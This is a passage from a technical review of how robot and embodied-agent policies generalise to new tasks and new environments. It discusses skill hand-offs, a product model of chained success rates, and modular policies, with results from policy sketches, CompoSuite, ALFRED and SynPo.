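LangForce, a method by Lian and colleagues, rewards actions that reveal which instruction the robot received. It does better than π0.5 on every test with a changed request but worse on every test with a changed layout. Difficulty alone cannot explain this reversal, because a harder test would lower both policies' scores. Xu and colleagues suspect that LangForce relies so heavily on language that it makes too little use of visual input.

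However, the two abilities can improve together. Xu and colleagues' method, APT, first trains the part of the policy that produces movements on images and actions alone, then adds instructions. It beats π0.5 on both new requests and moved objects in the Spatial and Object suites. In the Goal suite, it does better on new requests but worse on moved objects, and Xu and colleagues attribute the worse result to poor obstacle avoidance.

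### Steps that begin in an unfamiliar state

A policy may choose the right steps and perform each one well, yet fail when moving from one to the next. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) described this problem in robots that assemble furniture, where one step can end in a state that the policy for the next step cannot handle.

Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning*, turn this into a condition. Let $W(\pi_j)$ be the success region of the policy for step $j$, meaning all the starting observations from which it completes the step with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. If $o_j$ is what the robot observes when step $j$ begins, a reliable chain needs

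$$o_j \in W(\pi_j) \quad \text{for every step } j,$$

and the steps together must achieve the task. This gives the product a firmer basis. If every completed step leaves the robot inside the next success region, and the observation includes everything that matters, then $n$ steps succeed with probability at least $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, four steps succeed at least 66% of the time. No separate assumption of independence is necessary, because the region already accounts for the state that the previous step left.

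In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance suffers when skills are chained. They trained policies for skills such as moving to an object, grasping it and opening a door, and tested them in simulated household scenes. When each skill started from a clean snapshot of a human demonstration, it usually worked: grasping succeeded in 28 of 29 attempts, opening a door in 7 of 7 and moving to an object in 27 of 35. A language model then chained the same policies in the same scenes, so each skill started from wherever the last one had ended. On average, the robot completed 19.5% of the steps in the reference plan.

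Some of that shortfall comes from the length of the plans, and the product model can be used to estimate how much. If a robot stops at its first failure, the expected share of an $n$-step plan it completes is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s^k$. The skills succeeded in 90 of 104 isolated tests, or 87%, which predicts 44% progress on a twelve-step plan. If every step succeeded only 77% of the time, the rate for moving to an object, the prediction would still be 27%. The three tasks with twelve-step plans averaged 10% progress. The robot could retry failed steps, which should have put it above the prediction, although it had a time limit. These figures are rough because each task was run only three times, but the gap is large.

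A hand-off between skills can improve without any change to the skills themselves. The system first counted "move to the radio" as complete once the robot reached the right area. When Rui and colleagues required the radio to be within arm's reach, the robot moved closer and turned it on. The number of tasks solved rose only from none to one out of ten. Of the 130 attempts that failed under the stricter rule, 35 ended with the robot too far from the object, 37 failed because it could not find the right object, and 58 failed because it reached the object but could not grasp, press or place it. A vision-language model assigned these causes, so the counts are approximate.

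A starting state can be unfamiliar even when the arm is not in an awkward position. Yang and colleagues moved the arm back to a neutral position after every skill, so their chains of skills suffered only from changes in what the camera saw. In one example, a robot has learned to move an empty bowl to a cabinet, but the previous step has put a potato in the bowl. The potato changes the camera image without changing the movement the robot needs to make.

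More varied data did not solve this. Yang and colleagues generated altered scenes of this kind and enlarged the training set from 2,000 demonstrations to 57,000. On the altered skills, one method's success rate rose from 25% to 31%, another's stayed at 54%, and the other two fell from 67% to 54% and from 74% to 64%. The new data contained the right sort of change, so these networks may be poor at learning from such varied images, and larger models could do better.

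### The objection that the two failures are linked

The most serious objection is that the two kinds of generalisation are "coupled", as Jiang and colleagues put it, because a new sequence can create starting states that the individual skills have to cope with. The potato in the bowl, for example, is a change to the environment, but the robot caused it in its own previous step. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tasks, every demonstration takes a red block out of a drawer before putting a blue one in. A new composition skips the first step, so the robot has to place the blue block in a drawer that still holds the red one. If it fails, the new composition and the unfamiliar scene are both causes.

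If most compositional failures were like this, training that made each skill robust to unfamiliar scenes would fix them too. Some evidence supports this. Weltevrede and colleagues found that in the four-room grid world, the longer exploration that helped agents in both trained and new layouts also led them to act optimally in a larger share of all the states they could have reached in training. A state that is useless for one goal may be where a different sequence has to continue, so broad exploration could help with hand-offs as well as new starting points.

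A new room can also disrupt how well a policy follows the sequence of steps. *Are you doing what I say?* (Chiang, Yeh and colleagues, 2021) measured how often ALFRED policies focused on the instruction for the current step. For the original baseline, the figure fell from 59% in familiar rooms to 35% in new ones, where chance was 33%. For MOCA, a stronger policy, it fell only from 45% to 44%, yet task success fell from 19.2% to 3.8%. MOCA's losses therefore probably came from errors in carrying out the steps, as expected from the second premise, while the baseline also lost track of the sequence.

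Jiang and colleagues' results are mixed. In their system, a language model chooses among trained skills after reading notes on where each skill should work. It succeeded in 50% of tests with shifted objects and in 8 of 16 new compositions. Hiding all the notes lowered the scores to 20% and 2 of 16, so the notes helped with both. When they hid only the notes on how each skill should generalise and which states it was trained to start from, the scores were 45% and 3 of 16. Hiding these notes seems to hurt composition specifically, but the sample is small. The full system and the one without these notes had different results on seven compositions, and the full system solved six of them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

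### What survives, and what would refute the argument

Robustness to new environments can affect hand-offs between tasks. Some hand-off states, such as a full bowl or an open drawer, are similar to what a robot could find in a new room, so training in varied rooms may cover them. That training is less likely to cover states that only the robot's own actions produce, such as standing at the shelf with an empty hand and one mug still to fetch.

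The prediction about choosing the sequence still stands. Three of Zhang and colleagues' models set off towards the wrong object in a scene from training, before they had completed any step, so an unfamiliar state left by an earlier step cannot have caused the error. Policies with this fault should keep failing on new requests however many rooms they train in, as long as each room still comes with a single task.

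The product model also predicts how much training in more rooms should help. Suppose a policy attempts a new four-step chore in new rooms, and its probability of success is $q = 0.5$ for choosing the right sequence, 0.8 for each step and 0.9 for each hand-off. Its overall probability of success is about 0.15. If training in more rooms raises each step to 0.9 and changes nothing else, overall success should rise to about 0.24. A larger increase would mean that the extra rooms had also improved the hand-offs or the choice of sequence. Overall success of 0.6 would be close to 0.66, the maximum possible with each step at 0.9. If results like that were common when researchers added rooms but no new task types, the argument's conclusion would be wrong, because variety in environments would be enough to produce composition.

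Researchers could test the third premise by giving a policy the correct list of steps for a new composition and restoring a clean starting state before each step. If the premise is right, the policy's success rate should rise to roughly the product of its success rates on the individual steps. If it stayed far below that, the premise would be wrong, because the difficulty would lie somewhere other than the order of the steps and the state each step leaves for the next.

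## Modular policies: what is divided, and what division can guarantee

If training in more rooms improves how a policy carries out the steps of a chore but not how it chooses them, one remedy is to handle execution and choice in separate parts of the policy. Modular policies have separate parts, but designers divide them in several ways, and a division that helps with new chores may not help in new kitchens.

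### Four ways to divide a policy

The product model, with its separate terms for the choice of sequence ($q$), the steps ($s_i$) and the hand-offs ($h_i$), gives a prediction for each kind of division:

| What the designer separates | What should improve | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| One module per subgoal, with a controller that selects them | New orders of familiar steps | Each step in an unfamiliar room, and the hand-offs |
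| One module per task and one per robot or environment | New pairings of a trained task with a trained robot or room | Anything that has no trained module |
| Perception from action | Familiar chores in rooms that look different | The choice and order of steps |
| Planner from executor | Choosing the steps of a new chore | How well the executor performs each step |

With subgoal modules, the two-mug chore uses the "pick up" module twice. If that module's input doesn't identify the chore, it can't learn to stop after the first mug. But the "put" module still has to handle a shelf that already holds a mug. Dividing the policy gives it no experience of new kitchens, and may hurt performance there, because each module trains on only part of the data. The next section covers an experiment with subgoal modules in ALFRED.

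Using separate modules for tasks and rooms greatly reduces training. Ten chores and twenty kitchens need 30 modules, which can form 200 chore-kitchen pairs. SynPo, also discussed in the next section, factorises a policy this way. A twenty-first kitchen has no module, so the policy needs some experience there before it can use its chore modules.

A perception module that finds mugs in any kitchen gives the action module familiar input, which should raise $s_i$ in new rooms, but it doesn't help if a new mug needs a different grip. A planner, such as a language model that calls robot skills, should raise $q$ without changing $s_i$.

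These predictions assume that each module learns the part its designer intended, which is not guaranteed.

### Robot modules and task modules

Devin, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer*, divided the policies of simulated robot arms into task modules and robot modules. For robot $r$ and task $k$, the average action is

$$f_r\big(g_k(o_{\mathcal{T}}),\, o_{\mathcal{R}}\big).$$

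The task module $g_k$ receives observations about the task, such as the camera image. It passes a list of numbers to the robot module $f_r$, which combines them with the state of the robot's joints, $o_{\mathcal{R}}$, to produce motor commands. Training, rather than the designers, determines what the numbers mean.

Each of three experiments held out one pair of robot and task and trained on all the others. In the first, three arms learned to reach for blocks of four colours, and the held-out pair was a four-link arm and the black block. With the combined modules, the arm ended 0.08 to 0.28 units from the block in four test positions. It ended at least 1.16 units away with a random network, and at least 1.65 with the right robot module but the wrong task module. In the second experiment, a three-link arm had to pull a drawer sideways. The combined modules failed without further training but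 were a good starting point for learning the task. In the third, a four-link arm had to push a block to a target. The block ended 0.19 to 0.48 units from the target with the combined modules, and at least 0.94 units away with either baseline.

The modules could thus work in pairs that had never trained together. However, Devin and colleagues didn't compare them with a single network trained on the same pairs, so the experiments don't show that the division was necessary. They also tested only new pairings of familiar robots and tasks. On the environment-task grid, the robot belongs to the environment because it changes the effects of actions.

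### Policy sketches

Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, tested new sequences of steps. A policy sketch is a list of named steps, such as "get wood, use workbench" for making planks. Each name has its own small network, which acts until it chooses a "stop" action and the next network takes over. The agent isn't told what the names mean and has to learn this from rewards for whole tasks. It can do this more easily because several tasks share a step.

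In a two-dimensional crafting game, they held out two tasks of four steps each. These are the shares of tasks completed, in per cent:

| Policy | Trained tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One network that reads the whole sketch | 49 | 1 |
| One network per step | 89 | 77 |

Both policies received the sketch for the new task, so the modular policy had no extra information. The comparison is strong evidence that subgoal modules can help with a new composition, though it covers only two held-out tasks.

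The sketch also contributes to the success rate, because it gives the agent the sequence and so sets $q$ to 1. A success rate of 77% over four steps then corresponds to about 94% per step, including the hand-offs. When Andreas and colleagues hid the sketch and let the agent find the sequence by trial and error, it reached 76%, but that result is not zero-shot. The experiment did not separately test new environments.

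### Functional composition and CompoSuite

*Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, notes that "composition" means different things in policy sketches and in robot and task modules. A policy sketch puts one module in control at a time, whereas robot and task modules form a pipeline in which every module contributes to every action. The pipeline version, called functional composition, can't produce a new order of steps simply by rearranging modules.

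Mendez, van Seijen and Eaton (2022), in *Modular Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neural Composition*, write the best policy for a task as a chain of functions, $\pi^*(s) = m_1 \circ m_2 \circ \cdots$, in which each module solves one subproblem. Their grid world has 64 tasks, formed from four target colours, four kinds of object in the way and four sets of controls. Under one set of controls, the "turn left" command moves the agent forward. After training on some of these tasks, the modules earned high rewards on the others with no further training (zero-shot transfer). The method also sped up learning on 48 simulated robot tasks, but the changes needed to make training work there often prevented zero-shot transfer.

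CompoSuite is a larger benchmark of the same kind. It combines four robot arms, four objects, four obstacles and four objectives, such as pushing an object or putting it on a shelf, to make $4^4 = 256$ tasks (*Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, 2025). The arm, object and obstacle belong to the environment, and the objective belongs to the task. If training covers a random 224 of the 256 combinations, almost every held-out task has an environment that appeared in training with another objective. Like the tests with robot and task modules, this split tests generalisation to new pairings.

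The benchmark's first experiments used reinforcement learning. Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, later trained policies on recorded data, in some cases by behavioural cloning of an expert. The table gives success rates on held-out combinations in per cent:

| Training | One network | Modular |
|---|---|---|
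| Reinforcement learning, 224 tasks | 41 | 88 |
| Reinforcement learning, 56 tasks | 18 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning, 56 tasks, only one of them pick-and-place | 9 | 1 |
| Cloning an expert, 224 tasks | 73 | 88 |
| Cloning an expert, 56 tasks, only one of them pick-and-place | 6 | 13 |
| Cloning an expert, 56 tasks, only one with the IIWA arm | 2 | 11 |

In the rows with a single pick-and-place task or a single IIWA task, the test consists of other tasks with that element.

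With 224 training tasks, the modular policy does better under both training methods. With 56, the modular policy trained by reinforcement learning does worse than the single network, although the two do about equally well on their training tasks. A likely reason is that each module trains only on the tasks that include its element, on average 14 of the 56, while the single network trains on all of them. Modules therefore don't always reduce the number of combinations a policy needs to train on.

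The pick-and-place rows have the same kind of held-out task and the same number of training tasks, but which design does better depends on the training method. Neither design gets above 13%. This test resembles SCAN's "jump" test, in which that word appeared in training only by itself.

Only about 5 points of the modular policy's 15-point lead in cloning with 224 tasks are specific to new combinations, because it already led by 10 points on the training tasks (97% against 87%). A 5-point difference is too small to be sure of with three training runs and standard deviations of 2 and 5 points on the held-out scores. The expert was a modular network of the same general design, which may have made it easier for a modular learner to imitate.

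### Modules for goals that apply at the same time

A robot may also have to pursue two goals at once, such as collecting both mugs and plates. Successor features offer a way to combine them. Let $\phi_t$ be a list of features of what happens at step $t$, for instance whether the robot picked up a mug or a plate. The successor features $\psi^\pi$ are the discounted totals of these features that the robot can expect if it takes a given action and then follows policy $\pi$. If a task's reward is $\phi_t^\top w$, where $w$ is a list of weights, the value of the action is

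$$Q^{\pi,w}(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w.$$

Suppose the policy for collecting mugs has successor features $(3, 1)$ for its best next action, and the policy for collecting plates has $(1, 2)$. A new task that rewards both has weights $w = (1, 1)$, so the values are 4 and 3. The robot takes the action with the higher value, then repeats the comparison at the next step. If the values are exact, the resulting policy is guaranteed to do at least as well on the new task as each old policy. But if all the old policies do badly on the new task, the resulting policy may do badly too.

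Carvalho, Filos and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators*, used separate modules to learn the features and their expected totals. In a grid world, the agent learned to collect one of four categories of object at a time and then had to collect or avoid several. The modular agent was competitive with an undivided one given features by its designers. An undivided agent that learned its own features predicted rewards about as well as the modular one in training, but when the task was to collect all four categories, its average prediction error was 2.55, compared with 0.01 for the modular agent.

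A second experiment, in the Procgen game Fruitbot, combined the goals and also changed the layouts and the objects' appearance. The modular agent did best as the number of categories to collect increased. No agent did well when it had to avoid a category, because the game always moves the agent forward and dodging an object often led it into a wall. In MiniHack, a dungeon game, agents met monsters, teleportation traps and limited vision separately in training and then together on new maps. Agents with modular successor features and agents with undivided ones both succeeded every time in a small room and 75% of the time in a larger one.

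The Fruitbot and MiniHack tests change the environment and the combination of demands at the same time, so they can't show which change the modules helped with. The method also can't easily express the order of tasks. "Wash the mug before heating it" isn't a weighted sum of washing and heating, so one of the features would have to record which happened first.

### When new combinations are guaranteed to work

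Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove that some models must generalise to new combinations. They assume that the correct output $f$ has the form

$$f(z) = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1), \dots, \varphi_K(z_K)\big).$$

Each $z_k$ describes one part of the input, $\varphi_k$ processes that part alone, and $C$ combines the results. In the main example, $z_1$ and $z_2$ give the position, shape, size and colour of two shapes, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ draw them separately, and $C$ lays one drawing over the other.

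Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the test distribution and $\hat f$ the learned model. If $\hat f$ matches $f$ everywhere on $P$, it also matches $f$ everywhere on $Q$, provided that:

- The model uses the correct $C$ and the same division into parts.
- The functions are smooth enough for the proof to track how the output changes with each part.
- Training covers every value of each part that occurs in the test, which they write as $\text{supp}\,P_{z_k} = \text{supp}\,Q_{z_k}$ for every $k$. The combinations can be new.
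- Training pairs each value with enough different values of the other parts to reveal its full effect. If one shape always covers the corner of another, no model can learn what that corner looks like.
- The learned and true component functions agree at one starting point.

The fourth condition has a formula. For each value of part $k$, there must be a finite set $P'$ of training points that share that value and satisfy

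$$\text{rank} \sum_{p \in P'} \frac{\partial C}{\partial \varphi_k}\big(\varphi(p)\big) = M,$$

where $M$ is the number of dimensions in the output of $\varphi_k$. Full rank means that every dimension of that output leaves a trace in the data.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested this by training networks to draw the two shapes. In training, one shape varied while the other stayed at or near a fixed setting. A modular and an undivided network both fitted these images well. Over all combinations, the modular network scored an $R^2$ of 0.95 and the undivided network scored −0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average image. When the training images were a random sample of all combinations, the modular network scored 0.96 and the undivided network 0.93. Dividing the network therefore helped mostly when the combinations missing from training followed a pattern.

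Leaving some positions out of training lowered the modular network's score to 0.90, with the errors concentrated at those positions. This test is the closest counterpart to a new kitchen. The theorem's guarantee covers a kitchen that recombines familiar features, but not one with a feature absent from training.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. One version of the network could not satisfy the rank condition and still scored 0.98.

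### Two small cases that fail

Suppose the correct action is a single number, such as how far to turn the wrist, and depends on the object and the chore. Training includes three of the four combinations:

| | Heat | Wash |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | 2 | 4 |
| Apple | 3 | ? |

If $C$ adds the contributions of the object and the chore, the missing number is $3 + 4 - 2 = 5$. If $C$ multiplies them, it is $3 \times 4 / 2 = 6$. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so a policy with separate modules can still be wrong on the new combination if it uses the wrong $C$.

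Now suppose that $C$ is known to be addition, but training includes only heating the mug (2) and washing the apple (5). Every object and every chore has appeared, yet at least two solutions fit the data equally well. One gives the mug 0, heating 2, the apple 0 and washing 5, so washing the mug takes 5. Another gives the mug 0, heating 2, the apple 3 and washing 2, so washing the mug takes 2.

Connecting the training pairs solves this problem. The pairs can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each object and each chore and a line for each training pair. If the lines join all the points into one network, addition determines every missing number. With $n$ objects and $m$ chores, this takes at least $n + m - 1$ pairs. Similarly, an additive version of CompoSuite would need only 13 well-chosen tasks out of 256. In practice even 56 were far too few, which shows how much harder it is to learn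 modules that interact in complicated ways.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. Training first has to identify the modules, meaning that the data must determine what each one does, up to a change of labels. It makes sense to ask whether the modules will work together in a new case only after they have been identified. If training doesn't separate them, what the model learns remains tied to the contexts it came from.

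A household policy is also further from the theorem's assumptions than a network that draws shapes. Wiedemer and colleagues give their networks the true description of each part, whereas a robot has to extract it from a camera image. Their theorem requires a perfect fit in training, which few policies achieve. It also concerns a single output, while a chore takes many actions, each of which affects what the robot sees next.

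### Do modules learn their intended parts?

Dividing a policy network into modules doesn't guarantee that it will divide the problem in the same way. Devin and colleagues had this problem with only three robots and a few tasks. A robot module could learn a separate response to each task module it had trained with and then have no useful response to a new one. They limited the problem by passing fewer numbers between the modules and randomly setting some of them to zero during training, which makes it harder to encode which task is being performed.

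The difficulty is greater if the policy also has to learn which modules to use. The 2020 review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. The policy can't learn whether a combination is good until the modules in it work, but modules improve only when used in suitable combinations.

The best reply is to give each module only the information it needs. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a network that learned a function of the form $\chi[\psi_1(x_1) + \psi_2(x_2)]$, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ entering through separate modules. When the function was a bell-shaped surface, each module's output was a quadratic curve, as the formula requires. Carvalho and colleagues found that generalisation became much worse when they let the features and predictions depend on the states of all the modules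 together.

This reply works only if someone knows how to split the information. CompoSuite lists the positions of the arm, the object and the obstacle separately, but in a camera image they share the same pixels. The choice of modules is easier to automate. Mendez and colleagues had an agent try every combination of its existing modules on each new task and keep the best. Four modules of each of three types give 64 combinations, but ten of each of five types would give 100,000. The trials also use experience from the new task, so the result isn't zero-shot.

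### Can a large undivided network do as well?

The other main objection is that built-in modules may be unnecessary, because a network with enough varied training can learn to recombine what it knows by itself. The ordinary transformer that solved several of gSCAN's tests is one example. CompoSuite gives some further support. If its single network had merely reused the policy for the most similar training task, that policy's success on a held-out task should have predicted the network's success. It explained only 19% of the variation in the network's success, so the network was probably doing some recombining.

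In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of data given to vision models separately from the variety of combinations in it. Generalisation to new combinations improved with more variety but not with more data alone. With enough combinations, the models learned to represent an image as a sum of components, one for each concept, such as colour or shape. Uselis and colleagues prove that a model with this additive structure can generalise perfectly from a few combinations. The large pretrained models DINO and CLIP did better than chance but were not perfect, which suggests that they only partly have this structure.

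A network can therefore acquire something like modules without a designer, but size alone doesn't ensure it. The objection is strongest where training data include many combinations, so it is weaker for household training sets, which have hundreds of rooms but only a few task types. Modules don't remove the need for data with many combinations. According to He and colleagues, training language models on whole tasks helps because whole tasks show how skills interact, which practice on separate skills cannot do. A modular policy also has to learn those interactions unless its designer supplies them.

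That may explain why division made a large difference to the networks that drew shapes but little difference to the CompoSuite policies trained on an element in only one task. The drawing network had the correct rule for combining its parts built in. The CompoSuite modules had to be trained to work together, and a single task with the IIWA arm provided little of that training for the arm's module.

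## Two experiments that test modular policies on both kinds of shift

Most experiments on modular policies test only new combinations, or change the environment and the task together. Two studies tested the two changes separately. In the first, which used household chores in ALFRED, a policy with one module per kind of step did better than a monolithic policy on a new combination of steps. The second used small mazes and a policy called SynPo, which, according to its published table, gained a lot in new mazes but almost nothing on new tasks.

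### A module for each kind of step

Corona and colleagues split an ALFRED policy into eight modules, one for each type of subgoal, and added a controller that selects which module runs when. The controller splits the step-by-step directions into segments and labels each with a subgoal. For example, it should label "Walk to the sink. Pick up the pan" as "go to" followed by "pick up".

To do this, it gives every word $x_n$ of an instruction with $N$ words a tag $s_n$. The tag names a subgoal and marks whether the word begins a new segment. The probability of a whole sequence of tags is

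$$p(s_{1:N} \mid x_{1:N}) \propto \exp \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(U_{s_n} + B_{s_{n-1},s_n}\right).$$

The term $U_{s_n}$ measures how well the tag suits the word, given the rest of the instruction, and $B_{s_{n-1},s_n}$ measures how well the tag follows the one before it. The controller picks the tag sequence with the highest total. It predicted the exact order of subgoals 96% of the time on validation data.

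Each module has the same design as ALFRED's original monolithic network. At every moment it takes in the camera image, the previous action and the words of the instruction that seem most relevant, and it outputs an action. As with policy sketches, it runs until it outputs "stop". Corona and colleagues first trained the monolithic network on whole chores, then copied its parameters into all eight modules and trained each module further on its own kind of step. This gives a rarely used module, such as the one for slicing, a better start than its few examples alone would.

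Each module has access to the whole instruction and receives the internal state of the module before it. The "put" module could therefore still learn behaviour specific to one chore.

To test new combinations, Corona and colleagues removed two task types from training. One was Pick Two & Place, the two-mug chore. The other was Stack & Place, in which the agent puts an object into a portable container, such as a slice of tomato into a pan, and then moves both. The remaining training chores include all the necessary steps, but usually in a different order. The directions spell out the new order, so the policy only has to carry out the steps, not plan them.

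### Success on single steps

The main test scores one step at a time. It replays an expert's actions up to the start of the step and then lets the policy take over. These are the average success rates in per cent over three training runs, with a penalty for detours:

| Test | Monolithic | Modular |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar task types, trained rooms | 69 | 68 |
| Familiar task types, new rooms | 46 | 57 |
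| Pick Two, trained rooms | 29 | 37 |
| Pick Two, new rooms | 13 | 24 |
| Stack, trained rooms | 32 | 35 |
| Stack, new rooms | 17 | 19 |

Corona and colleagues conclude that modules improve generalisation both to new combinations and to new rooms. The gain was 11 points in new rooms and 8 on Pick Two in trained rooms, but these figures are not directly comparable because they average over different subgoals. The rows for familiar task types include all eight subgoals, while the rows for Pick Two and Stack include only going to a place, picking up and putting down, because the other subgoals had fewer than 50 validation examples.

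The breakdown for familiar task types shows why this matters:

| Subgoal | Trained rooms, monolithic | Trained rooms, modular | New rooms, monolithic | New rooms, modular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82 | 82 | 28 | 67 |
| Toggle | 98 | 97 | 42 | 73 |
| Slice | 34 | 37 | 25 | 39 |
| Put | 81 | 80 | 48 | 55 |
| Cool | 88 | 86 | 90 | 94 |
| Pick up | 37 | 41 | 25 | 28 |
| Heat | 82 | 80 | 89 | 85 |
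| Go to | 52 | 43 | 23 | 14 |

Cleaning and toggling account for 70 of the 85 total points the modules gain in new rooms. The averages for the held-out task types include neither subgoal.

### Comparing the same three steps

A fair comparison uses the same three subgoals in every row:

| Average of go to, pick up and put | Monolithic | Modular | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task types, trained rooms | 56.7 | 54.7 | −2.0 |
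| Familiar task types, new rooms | 32.0 | 32.3 | +0.3 |
| Pick Two, trained rooms | 29 | 37 | +8 |
| Pick Two, new rooms | 13.3 | 24.0 | +10.7 |
| Stack, trained rooms | 32.3 | 35.3 | +3.0 |
| Stack, new rooms | 17.0 | 19.3 | +2.3 |

The gain in new rooms disappears, while the gain on Pick Two remains, at 8 points in trained rooms and nearly 11 in new ones. On these three steps, modules helped with a new combination but not with a new environment. Most of the evidence comes from Pick Two, since the gain on Stack is only 2 or 3 points.

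The result doesn't depend on giving the three steps equal weight. Half the steps in Pick & Place and Pick Two are "go to", the step the modules do worst on. Counting "go to" twice turns the difference in new rooms into a loss of 2 points, but Pick Two still gains about 5 points in trained rooms and 8 in new ones.

The gains on cleaning and toggling could still be real, and a household robot does have to clean things in new kitchens. Modules might also have helped just as much with cleaning in a new combination, which the experiment did not measure. But ALFRED's validation data contain only four new rooms, so the result for cleaning may depend on one or two sinks. The monolithic network's scores are also unstable. Shridhar and colleagues' original version scored 54% on toggling in new rooms, 12 points more than the version that Corona and colleagues trained.

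It's also unclear why modules would help with cleaning in particular. Perhaps a module that only cleans can finish the usual series of actions even when the sink looks unfamiliar. But heating and cooling also follow a fixed series of actions, and the monolithic network had no trouble with them in new rooms.

On Pick Two, the modules helped with picking up and putting down. In trained rooms, the monolithic network's success at picking up fell from 37% on familiar task types to 21% on Pick Two, and its success at putting down fell from 81% to 48%. The modules' success fell less, from 41% to 35% for picking up and from 80% to 63% for putting down. Pick Two may contain harder examples of these steps, but both policies faced the same ones. The monolithic network's success probably fell further because it has to infer that a second "pick up" comes next, whereas the controller selects the right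 module.

For navigation, however, the success rate for "go to" fell from 52% to 18% for the monolithic network and from 43% to about 13% for the modules. The expert had left the room in a normal state, so the room's state at the hand-off can't be the cause. But the policy's internal state had followed an unfamiliar series of steps, which may have been enough to make it fail. The routes in Pick Two may also be harder.

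### Why whole chores did not improve

When the policies had to carry out a chore from the beginning, the gains all but vanished. These are the percentages of subgoals that each policy completed:

| Test on whole chores | Monolithic | Modular |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar task types, trained rooms | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| Familiar task types, new rooms | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Pick Two, trained rooms | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Stack, trained rooms | 1.3 | 1.5 |

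When the room and the task type were both new, neither policy completed a single subgoal.

Navigation explains most of this. Pick Two begins with "go to", and the modular policy is worse at navigating, so it often fails before its advantage at picking up and putting down can help. Under the product model, each of the eight steps succeeds at the rate measured separately, and the policy stops at its first failure. The monolithic network should then complete about 2.9% of the steps of Pick Two in trained rooms, and the modular one about 2.3%.

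The drop in navigation is odd, because the "go to" module started as a copy of a network that succeeded 52% of the time, then trained only on navigation and ended at 43%. It may have got worse because it also had to learn when to stop and hand over control, which the monolithic network never had to do in the middle of a chore.

### What else differed between the two policies

The modular policy differed from the monolithic one in more than structure. It was much larger, because most of each module's parameters are not shared with other modules, and it got a second round of training. Its training also used labels that mark where each step begins and what kind of step it is. A monolithic network with the same size, training and labels might have closed some of the gap, but Corona and colleagues did not test one.

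The statistical evidence is also weak. Corona and colleagues trained each policy three times and mark a difference as significant at either $p < 0.05$ or a lenient $p < 0.15$. If two policies were equally good, about one comparison in seven would pass the lenient threshold in a given direction by chance. The gain on Pick Two in new rooms passes the stricter threshold, but the gains on Pick Two in trained rooms and on Stack in new rooms pass only the lenient one.

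### SynPo: one description for the maze, one for the task

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesized Policies for Transfer and Adaptation across Tasks and Environments*, divided a policy by environment and task instead of by step. Their main test has 20 mazes, each 16 cells by 16, with five coloured treasures. A task is to pick up two treasures in a given order, such as red and then blue. This gives $5 \times 4 = 20$ tasks, and so 400 combinations of maze and task. The agent sees the nine cells around it and the positions of all the treasures, which change every episode. Picking up the wrong treasure ends the episode.

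SynPo stores a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each maze and each task. For maze $\varepsilon$ and task $\tau$, with embeddings $e_\varepsilon$ and $e_\tau$, the policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\psi_s^\top U(e_\varepsilon, e_\tau)\, \phi_a + b\right), \qquad U(e_\varepsilon, e_\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k(e_\varepsilon, e_\tau)\, \Theta_k.$$

Here $\psi_s$ describes what the agent sees, $\phi_a$ describes an action, and $b$ is a constant. The matrix $U$ determines how well each action suits each situation. $U$ is a weighted sum of $K$ matrices $\Theta_k$, which all mazes and tasks share. A small network computes the weights $\alpha_k$ from the two embeddings. For a new pairing, SynPo looks up both embeddings and computes the weights, which produces a policy without further training.

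SynPo learns by copying a planner that always takes the shortest path. This does not force the maze embedding to describe only the maze, so Hu and colleagues added two further objectives. One small network has to identify the maze from the agent's behaviour, and another has to identify the task, both using the embeddings. The task objective was crucial. Without the maze objective, SynPo still reached a high success rate, only a little more slowly.

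The comparison is better controlled than the one in ALFRED. The plain network, a standard multilayer network, receives the same kind of embeddings and trains with the same additional objectives, but it takes the embeddings as inputs alongside the observation instead of using them to weight shared matrices. A second baseline, the module network, follows Devin and colleagues' design, with a separate module for each maze and each task.

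### New pairings of familiar mazes and tasks

In the first test, every maze and every task appeared in training, but only in 144 of the 400 possible pairs. The scores are success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs:

| Policy | Trained pairs | New pairings |
|---|---|---|
| SynPo | 83.3 | 82.1 |
| Plain network | 69.0 | 66.1 |
| Version of SynPo that ignores the maze | 64.1 | 41.5 |
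| Module network | 50.9 | 30.4 |

SynPo is 16 points ahead of the plain network on new pairings, but it is also 14.3 points ahead on the pairs used in training. Only 1.7 points of its lead are therefore specific to recombination, well within the variation between training runs. The plain network scores 2.9 points lower on new pairings than on trained ones, so a network with no special rule for composition can handle new combinations of familiar mazes and tasks nearly as well as the pairs it was trained on.

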